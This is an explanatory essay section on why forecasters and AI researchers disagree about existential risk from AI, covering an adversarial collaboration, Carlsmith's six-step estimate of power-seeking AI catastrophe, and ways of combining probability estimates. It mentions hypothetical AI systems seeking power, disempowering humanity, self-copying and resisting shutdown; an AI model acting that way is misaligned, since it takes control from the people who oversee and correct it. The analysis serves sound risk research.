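If bias or misunderstanding caused the disagreement, a long and careful discussion might have reduced it. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried such a discussion in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The worried group had AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

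The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant. Participants argued on an online forum and in paired video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The sceptics also did extra reading on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The organisers therefore seem to have made more effort to inform the sceptics than the worried group.

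Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

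The two medians moved slightly closer, but the debate probably caused only part of this. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, which is why their median rose while their mean fell.

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups hadn't understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because each side could summarise most of the other's arguments well. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the worried group's views, had left out one of its main arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had made the opposite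 argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds, and participants made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the most useful for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried person by around 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

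A sceptic who expects her estimate of AI risk to change little may seem closed-minded when she is only being consistent, because arithmetic partly explains why the expected change is small. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might give later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she says 0.1% now, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will say 1% or higher in 2030, because a 10% chance of saying 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

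Different long-range expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes included a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction, so the similar figures don't show that the groups disagreed only about timing. Neither group can have had much evidence for forecasts over such a long period.

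The remaining explanation was that the groups had different general views of the world. The sceptics started from how slowly things usually change, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't establish whether these differences came from evidence, training or temperament. The institute suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious, because they met more deadlines. But there were only 11 people on each side, so this is just an idea for another study.

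The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly and could defend their positions. Such people may be unusually hard to persuade, which makes the result less surprising. But in the XPT, which had a much wider mix of participants, four months of discussion also moved neither side much, although its organisers paid people for persuasive arguments.

XPT participants had less chance to persuade each other. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another wrote, in a comment on Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that "barely any arguing happened, at least in my subgroup". The adversarial collaboration fixed much of this with calls and moderators, but its participants still hardly changed their minds. Lack of discussion is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the groups disagree.

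### Carlsmith's six steps

Splitting an estimate into steps can make a disagreement easier to locate. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. Superforecasters at the company Good Judgment later did the same. The table shows both sets of answers and their running products. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023.

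| Step | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and acts | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it useful | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
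| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought it twice as likely that people would be able to build advanced AI, would want to, and would find it hard to make safe. They were much more optimistic about the last three steps. Combining their first three answers with Carlsmith's last three gives an overall risk of about 10%, while combining his first three with their last three gives about 0.1%. The disagreement was therefore almost entirely about whether people would stop a dangerous system in time and how bad the result would be. Carlsmith also thought the final step was largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

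When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, they gave 1%, not 0.2%. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because multiplying medians can give a number that hardly anyone believes. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One says 10% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the third says 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%, but two of the three people think the overall probability is 9%.

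The main objection to Carlsmith's method is that multiplying the probabilities of several steps makes the final estimate too low. The multiplication is valid as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people may get the individual probabilities wrong. In particular, they may hesitate to give extreme answers, and the errors compound over six steps. If the right probability for each step is 95%, the total is 74%, but if people cautiously say 80% each time, it falls to 26%.

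People may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the later steps. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, we would know that companies had released dangerous systems and that existing safeguards had failed. Someone who estimates the probability of the next step using today's confidence in those safeguards will probably give too low a number. Some routes to catastrophe may also skip one of the steps.

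Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His own quick estimate was 77%, which he thought was probably still too low because of the same problem. But reluctance to give extreme answers can't explain most of the gap between him and Carlsmith. Carlsmith's 5% over six steps averages about 61% per step, while Soares's 77% averages about 96%. Someone might lower 96% to 90% out of caution, but hardly to 61%. Soares himself took the gap as a sign that they disagreed substantially about AI.

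In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland made the related complaint that Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, when he could have asked what would have to happen for humanity to reach safety. Caution about the probability of each step leads to a low estimate of risk under the first question and a high one under the second. For example, if safety also takes six steps and a cautious person gives each one 80%, the chance of reaching safety is 26% and the chance of failing is 74%.

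In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that the problem was real but replied that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to happen. Tversky and Kahneman's research supports him, since people who judge a whole chain of events at once tend to overestimate its probability. Carlsmith also added an appendix that uses fewer steps and reverses the question. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year after the report.

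Both errors are plausible, and these arguments don't show which is larger. Researchers could test this by having some forecasters estimate the probability of near-term events directly and others estimate it in steps, then scoring both groups' accuracy. For AI risk itself, someone can at least do the calculation both ways and, if the answers differ a lot, investigate why.

### Testimony and arguments

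Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk only slightly after reading the superforecasters' reviews. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions. But he recognised that their agreement would have made him more confident, so he had to become somewhat less confident when they disagreed. He was treating their numbers as testimony, which is evidence only to the extent that the people giving it are reliable.

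Showing that an expert is biased weakens or removes the support her testimony gives a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and an expert warns us that it is. If she would warn us 80% of the time when it is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, her warning should raise our estimate to about 31%. If she is biased and would warn us 70% of the time even when it is safe, the same warning should raise our estimate only to about 11%. If she would warn us no matter what, our estimate should stay at 10%, not fall below it.

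We can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. If someone claims that an AI system will resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, we can examine the reasoning and test real systems. It makes no difference whether the person wants to be famous or owns shares in an AI company.

Most arguments about AI risk also contain some testimony. Readers can check Carlsmith's multiplication, but the 40% he gave for disempowerment is a judgment, only as reliable as he is at making such judgments. Bias can also affect which arguments people find. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that confirmation bias acts at several stages of thinking, so its effects build up on complicated subjects. If a community spends years looking for reasons to worry and nobody looks as hard for reasons not to, most of the published arguments will be on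 one side, even if each is honest and carefully reasoned.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a different objection that would apply even if forecasters had no biases. It argues that past disasters and inventions differ too much from AI to provide a base rate, and that nobody has a theory good enough to calculate the risk, so governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate. This objection applies equally to estimates of 20% and 0.12%, so it can't justify treating the risk as negligible.

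### Combining 3% and 0.38%

Someone who can't tell which group is more biased might want to combine their estimates. The XPT's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Their simple mean is

(3% + 0.38%) / 2 ≈ 1.7%

The other common method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.03/0.97 ≈ 0.0309 for the experts and 0.0038/0.9962 ≈ 0.0038 for the superforecasters. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives about 0.0109, or a probability of 1.1%.

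The simple mean makes sense if one of the two groups is right and we think each is equally likely to be. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 3% and a 50% chance that it is 0.38%, which averages to 1.7%. The geometric mean makes sense if both groups are probably wrong by similar factors in opposite directions. The experts' odds are about 2.8 times the combined odds, and the superforecasters' odds are lower by the same factor.

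Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if new evidence doubles both groups' odds, the combined odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether we combine the estimates before or after the evidence arrives. But one tiny estimate can dominate the result. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the simple mean would have fallen only to 1.5%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to about 0.1%. This could easily matter in practice, since one sceptic in the adversarial collaboration began with an estimate of 0.0000001%.

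Both calculations so far give the groups equal weight, which is also an assumption. The next table shows how the answer changes with the weight given to the experts.

| Weight on experts | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Changing the weights matters at least as much as changing the formula. The XPT's short-range questions don't help much in choosing the weights, because the two groups were almost equally accurate on them. Every number in the table lies between the two original estimates, so neither formula can correct an error that both groups share. Ezra Karger said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that the experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong".

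The choice of averaging formula matters much more when people disagree more. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 20% and 0.12%. Their simple mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.
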